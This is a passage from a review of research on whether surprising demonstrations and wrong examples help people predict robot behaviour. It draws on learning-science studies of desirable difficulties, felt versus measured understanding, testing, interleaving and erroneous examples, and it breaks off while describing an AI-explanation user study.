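People who saw the surprising demonstrations also replayed them slightly more often and took about 18% longer on each test. They did better on hard cases, though this gain was barely statistically significant, and they did worse on easy cases by the same amount.

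Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often the viewer will face hard situations and how much harm a wrong prediction does in them. If a robot meets nine easy situations for every hard one, a viewer would predict its behavior correctly about 79% of the time after the surprising demonstrations and 85% of the time after the baseline ones. The surprising demonstrations would then be better only if a wrong prediction did more than nine times as much harm in a hard situation as in an easy one. That may be true of a self-driving car, but probably not of a robot vacuum cleaner.

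The study did not show a fall in felt understanding. The closest measure was a rating of how informative the demonstrations were, and those ratings did not differ significantly. Higher effort is not evidence of a fall either. Lee and colleagues did not report whether confidence was lower in the group that saw surprising demonstrations.

### Did the effort produce the gain?

The results suggest that the extra effort and the better predictions didn't occur together, although one would expect them to if surprising demonstrations were a desirable difficulty. The experiment had four groups, because Lee and colleagues also varied whether the demonstrations introduced the features gradually (for example, mud and steps before recharging). Introducing them gradually had no significant effect of its own on accuracy.

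| Demonstrations | Features introduced gradually? | Easy tests | Hard tests | Median effort rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | Yes | 91% | 45% | 3 |
| Surprising | No | 75% | 42% | 2 |
| Baseline | Yes | 88% | 35% | 2 |
| Baseline | No | 91% | 39% | 2 |

The group that showed the extra effort was not the one that did worse on easy tests. In two of the three games, Lee and colleagues gave the group that did worse less informative demonstrations than the method would normally have chosen, so that every group saw the same number. People who saw the full method, with surprising demonstrations and features introduced gradually, had the highest score on hard tests and did no worse on easy ones. This looks promising, but the differences between the four groups on hard tests were not significant.

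Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, later analysed the three games separately. The trade-off between hard and easy tests was significant only in the skateboard game, where surprising demonstrations raised accuracy on hard tests from 27% to 49% and lowered it on easy tests from 77% to 59%. A 22-point gain in one of three games adds about 7 points to the average, which accounts for the whole gain in the main result. But the rise in reported effort was significant only in the tile game (2.32 against 2.02), where people predicted no better. Lee ran this analysis after the fact, so it can't settle whether the effort caused the learning, but it gives little reason to think it did.

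The skateboard game may have left more room for surprise. The robot loses 0.175 points per step on the board instead of 1, so it sometimes walks away from its goal to fetch the board. If the goal is six steps away and the board is two steps in the opposite direction, the robot loses 6 points by walking to the goal. If it fetches the board, it loses 2 points for the steps, 1 for picking it up and 1.4 for the eight-step ride, or 4.4 in all. A viewer who expects the shortest route would be wrong, and few people would guess how far the robot will go for the board without seeing it do so.

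### Why easy tests got worse

Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. This is plausible because the method always picks the demonstration that most reduces uncertainty, so it tends to start with one that conveys a lot at once. In the mud example, a single route could take the robot around one patch and through the other. This would cut the angle from 180° to 12.5° in one step, so the method would choose it over either simple demonstration. An ideal learner would infer both limits on the penalty for mud, but someone new to the game might notice only that the robot avoided one patch and crossed the other.

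Lee adds that people needed the early demonstrations for the easy tests and the later ones for the hard tests. If people were still trying to understand the early demonstrations when the robot moved on, they would do worse on the easy tests. Lee and colleagues therefore added tests and feedback in their 2024 experiment.

But the explanation is incomplete, because anyone who had worked out the weights precisely enough for the hard tests should have found the easy ones simple. Lee therefore suspects that some people imitated the later demonstrations, which resembled the hard tests, without inferring the rewards behind them. A similar pattern had appeared in the 2021 study, where people who saw only highly informative demonstrations got 46% of the hard tests right, compared with 34% for people whose demonstrations built up gradually (p = 0.05). The first group did slightly worse on easy and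 medium tests, though this could have been chance.

If imitation explains the gain on hard tests, the gain may not extend to hard cases that look different from the last few demonstrations. In the 2021 study, people scored almost the same when they saw the gradual sequence backwards, which is also a reason to doubt explanations based on order. However, Lee and colleagues think their early measure of information was too crude to rank the examples clearly by difficulty.

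### Lower ratings with better predictions

Another part of the 2021 study comes closer to the full pattern. Half of its 108 participants saw uncluttered demonstrations in which each setting looked like the one before. For example, one more patch of mud might appear and the robot would change its path, which is close to a near miss. The other half saw cluttered demonstrations that differed more from each other. The similar, simple demonstrations raised accuracy on hard tests from 31% to 45% (p < 0.001) and did not significantly change accuracy on the other tests. But people rated them more puzzling (p = 0.02) and more effortful (p = 0.03).

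Puzzlement is closer than effort to a lack of felt understanding, but some people in this study mistook similar settings for identical ones, which may be why they were puzzled. They could not replay earlier demonstrations, and one participant thought they had seen the same distance twice with two different outcomes. Lee and colleagues also found their questions too vague, because people sometimes rated the effort of remembering the controls.

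One comparison in Lee's thesis does measure felt understanding, across three groups of 68 people. The first group received the robot's reward weights as numbers. The second, which came from the 2024 experiment, learned from demonstrations, practice tests and feedback. The third received both the weights and the teaching. Participants rated their understanding before the final tests.

| What people received | Felt understanding (out of 5) | Average regret |
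|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 4.21 | 0.66 |
| Demonstrations, practice tests and feedback | 3.65 | 0.24 |
| Both | 4.19 | 0.22 |

People who learned from demonstrations felt that they understood the robot less than people who were given a list of numbers, but they predicted its behavior much better. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001) and much larger in the skateboard game than in the delivery game. Surprise may have little to do with these results, because the demonstrations were compared with the numbers rather than with ordinary demonstrations, and practice tests had shown people their mistakes before they rated themselves. People who received both the demonstrations and the numbers felt about as sure as those with only the numbers and predicted as well as those with only the demonstrations, so people did not have to feel less sure to predict well.

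## Why can learning feel worse while working better?

In Lee's thesis, how well people felt they understood did not match how well they predicted. Psychologists who study memory have found similar mismatches for decades. For example, students often remember less when they study the way they prefer. The best-known experiments used paintings, short passages about sea otters and physics classes, so it is unclear how much of the explanation applies to robots.

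### Performance and learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) distinguishes performance, which is what people can do during practice or straight after it, from learning, which is what they can still do weeks later or in a new setting. A teacher watching a lesson can see only performance, which is often a poor guide to learning.

A 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik gave early evidence that rats can learn a maze without showing it. Some rats found food at the end of the maze every day, while others found none until day 11. Before then, the second group seemed to wander and made as many errors as rats that never got food. Once food appeared, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of the rats that had been fed all along.

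People can also perform well and learn little. When British postal workers learned to type a new system of postcodes, those who spread their practice over more days learned it better. But they were less satisfied with their training because they felt they were falling behind the workers who practised for hours each day, as they were during the training.

Spreading out practice works in schools too. Mawson and Kang combined 31 results from classroom studies with more than 3,000 students and found that spaced practice had an average advantage of 0.54 standard deviations over practice done all at once. But in a survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students wrongly chose concentrated practice as the better schedule.

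Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that, like spread-out practice, are harder at the time but help later. In a 2011 chapter, Elizabeth and Robert Bjork warn that many difficulties are undesirable for learners, both at the time and afterward.

In their theory of why some difficulties help, every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well the memory is tied to other things the person knows, and retrieval strength is how easily they can recall it now. Performance depends on retrieval strength. Studying adds less storage strength when the memory is already easy to recall, so reading a phone number twice in a row helps little, while rereading it the next day, when it is half forgotten, helps more.

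### How people judge their own learning

People can't inspect their own storage strength, so they estimate it from cues. A powerful cue is fluency, which is how easily they take in or recall the material. Psychologists measure these estimates by asking for a judgement of learning, a prediction of how likely the person is to remember something later.

Fluency can mislead people about what they will remember, although it is often a sensible cue because people easily recall what they know well. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment in which people answered easy general-knowledge questions and predicted how likely they were to later remember giving each answer. They expected to remember more of the answers that had come quickly, but they remembered more of the slow ones. In another experiment, three groups learned pairs of words and predicted how many they would remember, one group immediately,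 one after a day and one after a week. Their predictions were about the same, although people forget a great deal in a week.

The same cue may affect both judgements of learning and felt understanding, even though the first is about one's own memory and the second is about the robot. A video of smooth driving is easy to follow, and a viewer could mistake that ease for an ability to predict what the car will do.

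### Testing against rereading

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 students a passage of about 260 words, on the sun or on sea otters, and four periods to learn it. One group read the passage in all four periods. Another read it in three and spent the last writing down whatever they could remember. A third group read it in one period and took this recall test in the other three, without finding out what they had missed.

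Everyone then rated how well they would remember the passage in a week. Half of each group took a final test five minutes later, and the other half a week later.

| | Four periods of reading | Three of reading, one test | One of reading, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times they read the passage | 14.2 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| Predicted memory in a week (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Recalled after 5 minutes | 83% | 78% | 71% |
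| Recalled after a week | 40% | 56% | 61% |

The students who only read the passage expected to remember it best, and a week later they remembered it worst. They had read it about four times as often as the students who took three tests. (The two groups that took tests did not clearly differ from each other, either in their predictions or in what they recalled after a week.)

Which method looks better depends on when students are tested. After five minutes, the scores were in the same order as the students' predictions, so a researcher who had stopped there would have recommended rereading and concluded that the students had judged the methods well. The reversal can take less than a week. In an earlier experiment with 120 students, those who reread a passage once recalled more after five minutes than those who took one test (81% against 75%), but less after two days (54% against 68%).

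Psychologists call this the testing effect. Roediger and Karpicke offer several overlapping explanations. The simplest is that the final test requires recalling the passage, which people practice when they recall it but not when they reread it.

### Mixed against grouped paintings

Robot studies usually ask people to apply what they have seen to new cases. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, tested something closer to that kind of task. They showed 120 students six landscapes by each of 12 little-known artists, for three seconds each, with the artist's name below. The students saw all six paintings in a row for half of the artists, and saw the other artists' paintings mixed together.

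Kornell and Bjork expected grouping to work better, because it should help students notice what an artist's paintings have in common. After counting backwards for 15 seconds, the students saw new paintings and chose the artist from a list. In the first round of the test, before feedback could have helped much, they were right 61% of the time for the artists they had seen mixed and 35% for the artists they had seen grouped. In a second version, 72 other students saw either all the artists mixed or all of them grouped, and the scores were 59% and 36% respectively.

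The students might have learned the grouped artists' styles just as well but forgotten the names. To check, Kornell and Bjork asked 80 more students only whether each new painting was by an artist whose work they had already seen. These students recognised 77% of new paintings by the mixed artists and 67% by the grouped ones, with similar rates of false alarms.

After the first test, Kornell and Bjork asked the students which arrangement had helped them learn more. Mixing had produced better scores for 78% of the students, but 78% said that grouping was at least as good. So at least 56% scored better with mixing but did not think it had helped them more.

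The test itself didn't correct the students' mistake. When Kornell and Bjork asked 28 of them whether each artist's paintings had been grouped together, the students identified the grouped artists correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. They couldn't connect their right and wrong answers with the two arrangements, so they probably judged by how the paintings had felt to study.

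The benefit of mixing appeared almost immediately, so a difficulty can help even without a delay before the test, if the test uses new cases. However, students compared two ways of studying but were not asked how well they thought they knew each artist, so the felt measure is narrower than felt understanding.

### Why mixing helps, and when grouping is better

Mixing puts paintings by different artists next to each other, which makes their differences easier to see. It also leaves more time between paintings by the same artist, and spacing out repetitions can itself help memory. Kang and Pashler (2012), in *Learning Painting Styles*, separated these effects by keeping each artist's paintings together but putting unrelated cartoons between them. This added time without adding contrast, and students did no better than with ordinary grouping. Mixing did help, as did showing paintings by several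 artists on the screen at once, but showing several paintings by the same artist at once did not.

Photographs of butterflies gave a similar result. Students who saw the photographs without interruption later identified 36% of the species they had seen mixed and 21% of those they had seen grouped. When a trivia question separated each photograph from the next, they identified 29% of the mixed species and 28% of the grouped ones. The questions seem to have stopped students from comparing each butterfly with the last one. Longer gaps between photographs of the same species also helped when the species were mixed and nothing interrupted the comparisons. As with the paintings, most students thought grouping had taught them more.

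For the arm that drops transparent glasses, the two categories are the objects it holds and the objects it drops. A video that alternates between them gives a viewer many chances to see how they differ, while a video that shows all the successes before the failures gives her only one.

Grouping is better when the hard part is seeing what the members of a category share. Kornell and Bjork devised a task of this kind in which students had to find the one word that completes six phrases, such as "fire" for "___ cracker", "___ truck" and "___ arm". The puzzles were nearly impossible when the clues for different words were mixed together. The 20 students later remembered 34% of the answers when the clues had been grouped and 22% when they had been mixed. Similarly, if the robot arm drops a vase, a wine glass and a jug, a viewer is more likely to notice that all three are transparent if she sees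 the drops one after another.

How easy the categories are to tell apart also matters. Kornell and Bjork cite a 1956 experiment in which people learned categories of simple drawings, such as drawings with a circle near the top. Grouping worked better there, perhaps because people didn't need help distinguishing the categories.

In *Similarity matters* (2019), Brunmair and Richter combined 59 studies of mixing and found an average advantage of 0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical learner who studied mixed examples would score higher than about 66% of those who studied grouped ones. This effect is moderate, and smaller than the effect for paintings alone. It measures only what people learned, not how they felt.

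### Active classes and lectures

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) taught 149 Harvard students two physics topics, static equilibrium and fluids, in an ordinary university course. Each student had a lecture on one topic and an active class on the other. Students felt they learned less in the active classes but scored higher after them.

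Both kinds of class used the same handouts, problems and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor gave them the solution. At the end of both kinds of class, students rated the class and then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

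Test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures, while felt learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower (p < 0.001 for both). If both measures are normally distributed, the typical student from an active class would score higher than about 68% of students from the lecture but rate her learning lower than about 71% of them did.

Deslauriers and colleagues measured felt learning by combining students' ratings of four statements: that they had enjoyed the class, that they had learned a great deal, that the instructor was effective, and that they wanted all their physics classes taught that way. This partly measures how much students liked the class, but the result was almost the same when the researchers used only the statement about learning a great deal.

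The reported negative correlation between felt and actual learning is based on group averages. Average scores rose while average ratings fell, but that doesn't mean the students who felt worst had learned the most.

Of 17 students interviewed, 15 found the active class disjointed, 14 described frustration or confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Deslauriers and colleagues think students misjudged their learning because they took the effort as a sign of poor learning and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign of good learning.

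Their statistical support for this is weaker than it looks. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, and once the analysis controlled for these ratings, the type of class made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. Deslauriers and colleagues treat the ratings as a measure of fluency, and in further interviews students said they took effectiveness to mean clear, organised and smooth teaching. But students who feel they have learned a lot will probably rate the instructor as more effective for that reason, so the feeling of learning could explain the ratings instead.

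### When active classes feel better too

*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern among 146 medical students, using nearly the same design and the same four statements. The students learned about high blood pressure and how to read heart traces.

| Active class compared with lecture | Felt learning | Test score |
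|---|---|---|
| Physics students | 0.56 lower | 0.46 higher |
| Medical students | 0.56 higher | 0.27 higher |

*Differences in standard deviations.*

The medical students learned more from the active class and noticed that they had. They may have struggled less, since they had only a minute or two to discuss each multiple-choice question before the instructor explained the answer. They had also taken team-based classes in their first year, so the format was more familiar to them. No study has directly tested either explanation.

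Other comparisons are just as mixed. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes*, a study of 39 students, Allen and Baughman (2016) found both higher knowledge and higher confidence after an active workshop. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. In *Transforming a Large-Enrollment Neuroscience Course With Active Learning*, students' ratings of how much the course had deepened their understanding hardly differed between the two formats.

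A better method of teaching therefore doesn't have to feel worse. Deslauriers and colleagues also tried to change how active learning feels in another course, where the instructor gave a 20-minute talk near the start about why active classes can feel worse than they are. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students reported feeling more positive about the effectiveness of active learning. There was no comparison class without the talk, so it isn't clear how much of the change the talk caused.

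### The illusion of explanatory depth

Felt understanding can also fall without any lesson. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as a zip, a lock and a flush toilet. People then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how some of these devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, even though nobody had told them anything new, because they had tried to explain the devices and found that they couldn't.

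Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as how to carry out a familiar procedure or what happens in a film. One reason they give is that people can see many of a device's parts while using it, and mistake this visible information for knowledge they have in their heads.

A robot might produce the same illusion. The passenger who has watched her car drive well may feel that she knows how it decides when to stop. If asked to write down the rule, she might get no further than "when something is in the way", and she would probably then rate her understanding lower. She would have learned nothing new about the car, and her predictions of what it will do might not improve.

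The order of a study's questions therefore matters, because people who rate their understanding after trying to explain or predict the robot's behavior may give lower ratings than people who rate it right after watching the same clips. The practice tests in Lee's thesis may have lowered ratings in this way.

### Effort and discovery

People can lose confidence because studying was hard work, or because they discovered something they hadn't known. The physics students seem to be an example of the first. They had learned more than they thought, so their lower ratings were a mistake. A viewer who sees the arm drop a glass for the first time is an example of the second. The clip takes no effort to watch, but she now knows that she can't predict how the arm will handle some objects, so she is right to be less sure.

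A presentation that is harder to follow can make people less confident without teaching them more. Deslauriers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. People who saw the halting lecturer expected to remember less, but they remembered as much as those who saw the fluent one. A shaky video of a robot might have the same effect.

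A study could separate the two causes by varying them independently.

| | The robot does what viewers expect | The robot fails in a way they don't expect |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear video** | Little effort, no discovery | Discovery |
| **Video that is hard to follow** | Effort | Effort and discovery |

Ratings should be lower in the bottom row if effort lowers felt understanding, and lower in the right-hand column if discovery does.

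Measuring confidence in each prediction would also help. Someone who has just discovered that the arm drops glasses should become less sure about glasses but stay sure about plates. Someone who is just tired or confused will probably be less sure about both. Averaging confidence across all predictions would hide this difference.

### What has to hold for robots

In the experiments with passages, paintings and physics, the groups had the same material, and only the order or the activity changed. Many robot studies give the groups different material. A viewer who sees a failure learns a fact about the robot that a viewer of successes doesn't, so she may predict better without having thought any harder. If so, the failure helps because it adds information, not because it is a desirable difficulty. Lee and colleagues' 2022 study came closer to a fair test by comparing two sets of demonstrations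 that were equally informative in theory, but the extra effort and the better predictions didn't occur together.

The difficulty also has to make people do something useful, such as recalling, comparing or working out a rule. Watching a robot crash doesn't require any of these. Asking viewers to predict what the robot will do before they see it is much closer to the recall tests in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. The practice tests in Lee and colleagues' 2024 experiment did this, but they came with feedback and extra demonstrations, so their own effect isn't clear. (Classroom lessons that ask students to find the error in a wrong answer are another way to make them work.)

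The test has to measure what the difficulty improves. Robot studies often do this, because predicting the robot in new situations is a test of transfer. But few of them test people after a delay, even though the owner of the table-clearing arm will still have to remember about the glasses next month. Most collect predictions in the same session as the demonstrations, and rereading beat testing when the test came that soon. These studies could miss a benefit that takes two days to appear, and they can't show whether any benefit they find will last. Soderstrom and Bjork recommend measuring both transfer and long-term retention.

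Finally, people must be able to overcome the difficulty, and whether they can depends partly on what they already know. Roediger and Karpicke's students could recall about 70% of the passage on their first test. Soderstrom and Bjork note that recall practice stops being desirable when people can't recall the material. Students who saw the clues for "fire" scattered among other clues had little chance of finding the word. Sequeira and Gervasio's most varied summary of the Frogger agents may have confused people for the same reason. A few practice predictions could have shown whether viewers were working through the difficulty or stuck.

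## Do people learn more from studying wrong examples?

Many 11- and 12-year-olds think that 0.625 is larger than 0.82, because 625 is larger than 82. A teacher can set problems that reveal this mistake and mark the answers, or she can show students a wrong answer based on the same mistake and ask them to find, explain and correct the error. In two studies of decimals, students who worked on erroneous examples liked the lessons less than students who solved the problems themselves, but scored higher a week later. The only direct test with robots, a small experiment, found no significant benefit.

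### Correcting someone else's decimals

Both decimal studies used a web-based program with problems about four common misconceptions. In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) describe what a student does with each wrong answer:

1. She reads a word problem and an invented student's solution, which the program marks as wrong.
2. She picks the best explanation of the mistake from a list.
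3. She corrects the solution, for example by putting the decimals in the right order.
4. She picks an explanation of why the new answer is right, then answers one or two questions about what advice would help.

Students who studied wrong examples found out at each step whether they were right, and they couldn't go on until they were. The comparison group solved the same problems from scratch and then picked an explanation of the correct answer. Both groups did ordinary practice on every third problem.

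Self-explanation is psychologists' term for putting one's reasoning into words, and Narayan cites studies in which it helped medical students and schoolchildren learning science. Both decimal groups did some self-explanation by choosing from lists, but only one had to explain a mistake.

In the first study, *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) taught 208 students in two groups, one of which corrected wrong answers. The groups did not differ significantly on a test straight after the lessons, but a week later the students who had corrected wrong answers were ahead by 0.62 standard deviations. McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) repeated the study with 390 students in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* and again found no significant difference at first and an advantage after a week, this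 time of 0.33 standard deviations. The students who had corrected wrong answers liked the lessons less (by 0.21 standard deviations) and found the program harder to use (by 0.37).

Richey and colleagues later combined the data from all 598 students.

| | Solved problems | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score straight after the lessons | 64% | 67% |
| Score a week later | 68% | 73% |
| Estimated share of problems with confusion or frustration | 25% | 34% |

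The later difference is about two questions on a 46-question test. Only the later difference is significant (p < 0.001, compared with p = 0.14 for the earlier one), but the gap grew only from 3 points to 5, so the benefit may have been there from the start but too small to detect. Slower forgetting doesn't explain the wider gap, because both groups scored higher after a week in which their teachers had agreed not to teach decimals.

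Much of the benefit came from questions about one misconception, that decimals between 0 and 1 are less than zero. On these questions, students who had corrected wrong answers improved by 15 percentage points over the whole study, compared with 8 for the other students. The differences for the other three misconceptions were not significant.

Adams and colleagues also found that students who had corrected wrong answers were 0.49 standard deviations better at judging which of their own test answers were right. A robot's user needs the same skill to know which of her predictions to rely on. But neither study shows the full pattern in the hypothesis, because students who are less satisfied with a lesson can still feel that they understand decimals.

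### Did the confusion help?

There is reason to expect that people would learn more from wrong examples. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* describes a theory in which people learn by getting stuck, reflecting on why and repairing what they know. A wrong solution may be more likely than a correct one to get them stuck. Richey and colleagues therefore predicted that students who were more confused and frustrated would learn more.

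The researchers had to infer students' confusion and frustration from records of what they did in the program. Two of the researchers labelled 1,600 attempts at problems. They counted a student as confused or frustrated if, for example, she placed a number too high on a number line, then too low, then too high again. The researchers then trained a second program on these labels and used it to judge more than 27,000 attempts.

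The students who corrected wrong answers seemed more confused and frustrated, but in both groups, students who showed more confusion and frustration did worse. The correlation with scores a week later was −0.73, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for students' prior knowledge. They concluded that wrong examples helped students learn despite the confusion.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited by how they measured confusion. The strongest sign of confusion in their detector was the number of wrong attempts, so many of the students it picked out were simply getting things wrong and would probably do badly on a later test too. Problems with a wrong solution also had four or five steps, while ordinary ones had two or three, which gave students more chances to make the mistakes that counted as confusion. The true difference in how students felt may be smaller than the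 measured difference between 34% and 25%.

The link between struggling and low scores was weaker among students who corrected wrong answers. Richey and colleagues suggest that these students were often struggling to make sense of a mistake, which may be useful, whereas the others were struggling to find an answer. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of struggle apart.

### Students who know too little to see the mistake

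Richey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Große and Renkl (2007) on probability problems, in which some students saw only correct solutions and others saw a mixture of correct and wrong ones. The mixture helped students who already knew a lot to later solve unfamiliar kinds of problem, but students who knew little did worse with it than with correct solutions alone. This makes sense, because a student has to know roughly how a solution should go before she can work out why one fails.

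The decimal program gave students much more help by telling them that the solution was wrong, listing possible explanations and checking every step. According to The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors*, the method worked there for students of varying ability. A review of 40 studies, summarised in the University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Wrong answers, right learning*, found that the benefits of wrong examples depend strongly on the prompts and feedback that come with them, how complex the task is and what the learner already knows.

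Asking for explanations doesn't always help either. In *Effects of Self-Explaining Feedback on Learning from Problem-Solving Errors*, Zhang and Fiorella (2024) asked physics students to explain their own mistakes after getting feedback. In their first experiment, with 131 students, this helped them correct the errors and solve similar problems, but only with one of the two feedback designs. It did not help them solve less similar problems.

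### Physics videos that voice the misconception

The students in these studies had to do something with each mistake. In *Saying the wrong thing*, Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008) tested whether just hearing a misconception is enough. First-year physics students at the University of Sydney each watched one of four online videos about Newton's first two laws of motion.

One example in the videos was a juggler's ball. Once the ball has left the hand, gravity is the only force on it (ignoring air resistance), but many people believe that the upward force from the hand stays in the ball and gradually dies away, and that gravity then takes over. The shortest video gave only the correct physics, and a longer version added interesting facts that were not on the test. In a third video, the speaker also stated common misconceptions and explained why they were wrong. The last was a scripted conversation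 in which a student voiced the same misconceptions and a tutor helped her see the problems with them.

Everyone answered the same 26 multiple-choice questions before and after watching.

| Video | Length | Average gain (out of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct physics only | 7 min 2 s | 1.77 |
| Correct physics and extra facts | 11 min 22 s | 2.41 |
| Misconceptions stated and refuted | 9 min 33 s | 4.41 |
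| Conversation with a tutor | 11 min 22 s | 4.77 |

The two videos with misconceptions beat the shortest one by 0.79 and 0.83 standard deviations. The video with extra facts was as long as the conversation but produced about half the gain, so extra time doesn't explain the difference. Students with little or moderate training in physics gained significantly more from the misconceptions. The most advanced students showed a similar but non-significant trend, perhaps because they already scored too high to improve much.

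Students took part online in their own time, and the analysis covers only 364 of the original 678. Some of the others gave up partway or watched more than one video. Leaving them out may have made the randomly assigned groups less comparable, although the groups' scores before the videos did not differ significantly.

Muller, Sharma and Reimann (2008) also interviewed students about such videos in *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change*. The interviews suggested that students worked more actively to understand the material when a video raised misconceptions. Those who watched the conversation saw themselves as similar to the student in it. This may be why the conversation worked, since viewers who share her belief hear the tutor question it. But these remarks are about how students watched, so they don't show whether students felt they understood less.

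The gains were immediate, so the benefit of studying wrong ideas doesn't always take a week to appear. However, Muller, Bewes and colleagues mention earlier research in which some students read texts of this kind and took a misconception as support for what they already believed, because the text did not reject it directly enough. Wrong examples of a robot's behaviour carry the same risk if the label marking them as wrong is easy to miss.

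### Correcting a robot's path

Narayan applied the classroom method to robots in her Carnegie Mellon thesis. Participants learned about two robots from earlier experiments by Lee and colleagues: the delivery robot, on a four-by-three grid, and the robot that can fetch a skateboard, on a six-by-five grid. The demonstrations and practice settings were the same as in Lee and colleagues' 2024 study, and coloured shapes again represented the mud and other objects.

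Everyone learned about both robots, but what they did in the practice tests depended on their group:

- The **prediction group** drew the path they thought the robot would take.
- The **explanation group** drew the path and explained their answer in a text box.
- The **correction group** saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, then drew the right path and explained that too.

Narayan took the wrong paths from answers that Lee and colleagues' participants had given. If most of the people who failed a practice test had drawn the same wrong path, she used that one. Otherwise, she looked for different paths that earned the same total reward and could come from the same false belief. In one test, people had cut through the mud in two different ways, and both made sense only if the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two extra actions. Together these paths made up most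 of the wrong answers, so she could use the more common one to represent both.

Participants predicted the robots' paths in new settings in a final test right after the lessons and in another 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan added the second test because the benefits of wrong examples in classrooms often take time to appear. She expected the correction group to predict best, improve most by the second test and rate the practice tests as most helpful, but also to find the learning most taxing.

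Thirty-nine people took part and 30 returned for the second test. The type of practice had no statistically significant effect on the number of correct predictions or on regret in either test, or on how much either changed between tests. It also had no significant effect on mental effort or on people's ratings of whether the practice had improved their understanding. The p-values ranged from 0.23 to 0.93.

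The averages did move in the direction Narayan had hoped. The explanation and correction groups got slightly more predictions right on the second test than on the first, while the prediction group got fewer right. In the thesis's abstract, Narayan concludes that the new methods improve retention, which is a stronger claim than the results support. Even if the type of practice made no difference, the prediction group would have come last by chance about one time in three.

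The trend is also weak support for wrong examples in particular, because the correction group wrote explanations too. Only a comparison with the explanation group can show what the wrong paths added, and regret fell the most in the explanation group. That group also lost the most people, with only 8 of its 13 members returning.

It is unclear from the ratings whether wrong examples affected felt understanding. Narayan expected people to find common mistakes informative. She suggests that the wrong paths may instead have confused participants by contradicting their beliefs, and that participants took the confusion as a sign that they understood less. She bases this on her pilot sessions, where people favoured tests that confirmed their beliefs. Such an effect would be half of the hypothesised pattern, but her explanation is a conjecture about a difference that was not significant.

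### What a study of this size could detect

A study can miss a real effect if it has too few people. For a comparison of two equal groups, a common rule of thumb is

people needed per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. With that many people, the study has about an 80% chance of a significant result (p < 0.05) if the effect is real.

| Size of the effect | People needed per group |
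|---|---|
| 0.33, as in the larger decimal study | 147 |
| 0.62, as in the smaller decimal study | 42 |
| 1.2 | 11 |

Narayan had 12 to 14 people in each group for the first test and 8 to 12 for the second. Suppose correcting wrong paths helped people as much as correcting decimals did in the smaller study. Comparing the 10 people who returned from the correction group with the 12 from the prediction group would then have had about a 28% chance of detecting the effect, or about 11% if the effect were the size found in the larger study. Narayan says future studies would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40. Forty would be about right for detecting the effect found in the smaller decimal study, but far too few for the one found in the larger study.

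Her results are therefore compatible with a moderate benefit, no effect or moderate harm. The study could just as easily have missed a moderate fall in people's ratings of their own understanding, so it can't be placed in the table of four outcomes.

A larger study with the same design might still find little difference between the groups, because the prediction group saw wrong paths too. Whenever they made a mistake, the feedback showed their own path next to the right one. Someone who thought mud carried only a small penalty would draw a path through it and then see the comparison that the correction group was meant to learn from. The wrong paths shown to the correction group mainly helped people who would not have made those mistakes themselves. The decimal data may show a similar pattern. On problems involving the most common misconception, that longer decimals are larger, students who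 worked alone struggled about as much as those who corrected wrong answers, and improved nearly as much.

A wrong path can also make the practice too easy. If there are only two sensible routes and the program marks the muddy one as wrong, the viewer can draw the other without thinking about how much mud counts against a route. The explanations were supposed to prevent this, but Narayan noticed that some were very short or made no sense. Students using the decimal program could not continue until they chose the right explanation, whereas her participants could type anything. She suggests trying multiple-choice explanations, and showing wrong paths as demonstrations instead of tests, which would be closer to the physics videos.

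## When people use AI systems, how far do felt and measured understanding come apart?

Few robot studies record both how well people feel they understand the robot and how well they predict it. Research on other AI systems adds limited evidence. Of the 97 user studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed, 22 asked people to rate their understanding and 25 tested it, but only nine did both. Researchers also tend to compare kinds of explanation, such as text and charts, and seldom compare hard examples with ordinary ones, so their results are only indirect evidence about the hypothesis.

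### Showing how a decision adds up

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested explanations of a program that rated applications to a master's course. The program weighted 15 attributes of each applicant, such as test scores, and added them up to give one of four verdicts, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

Each of the 199 participants had one of five displays. One only listed the attributes. The other four showed applicants with the program's verdicts. Two of these only let people browse the applicants, and the other two let them change an applicant's details and see what happened to the verdict. One display in each pair also had a bar chart of how the attributes added up.

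Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more, and rated how well they understood the program. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes so that people couldn't answer every question from their own ideas about what universities want.

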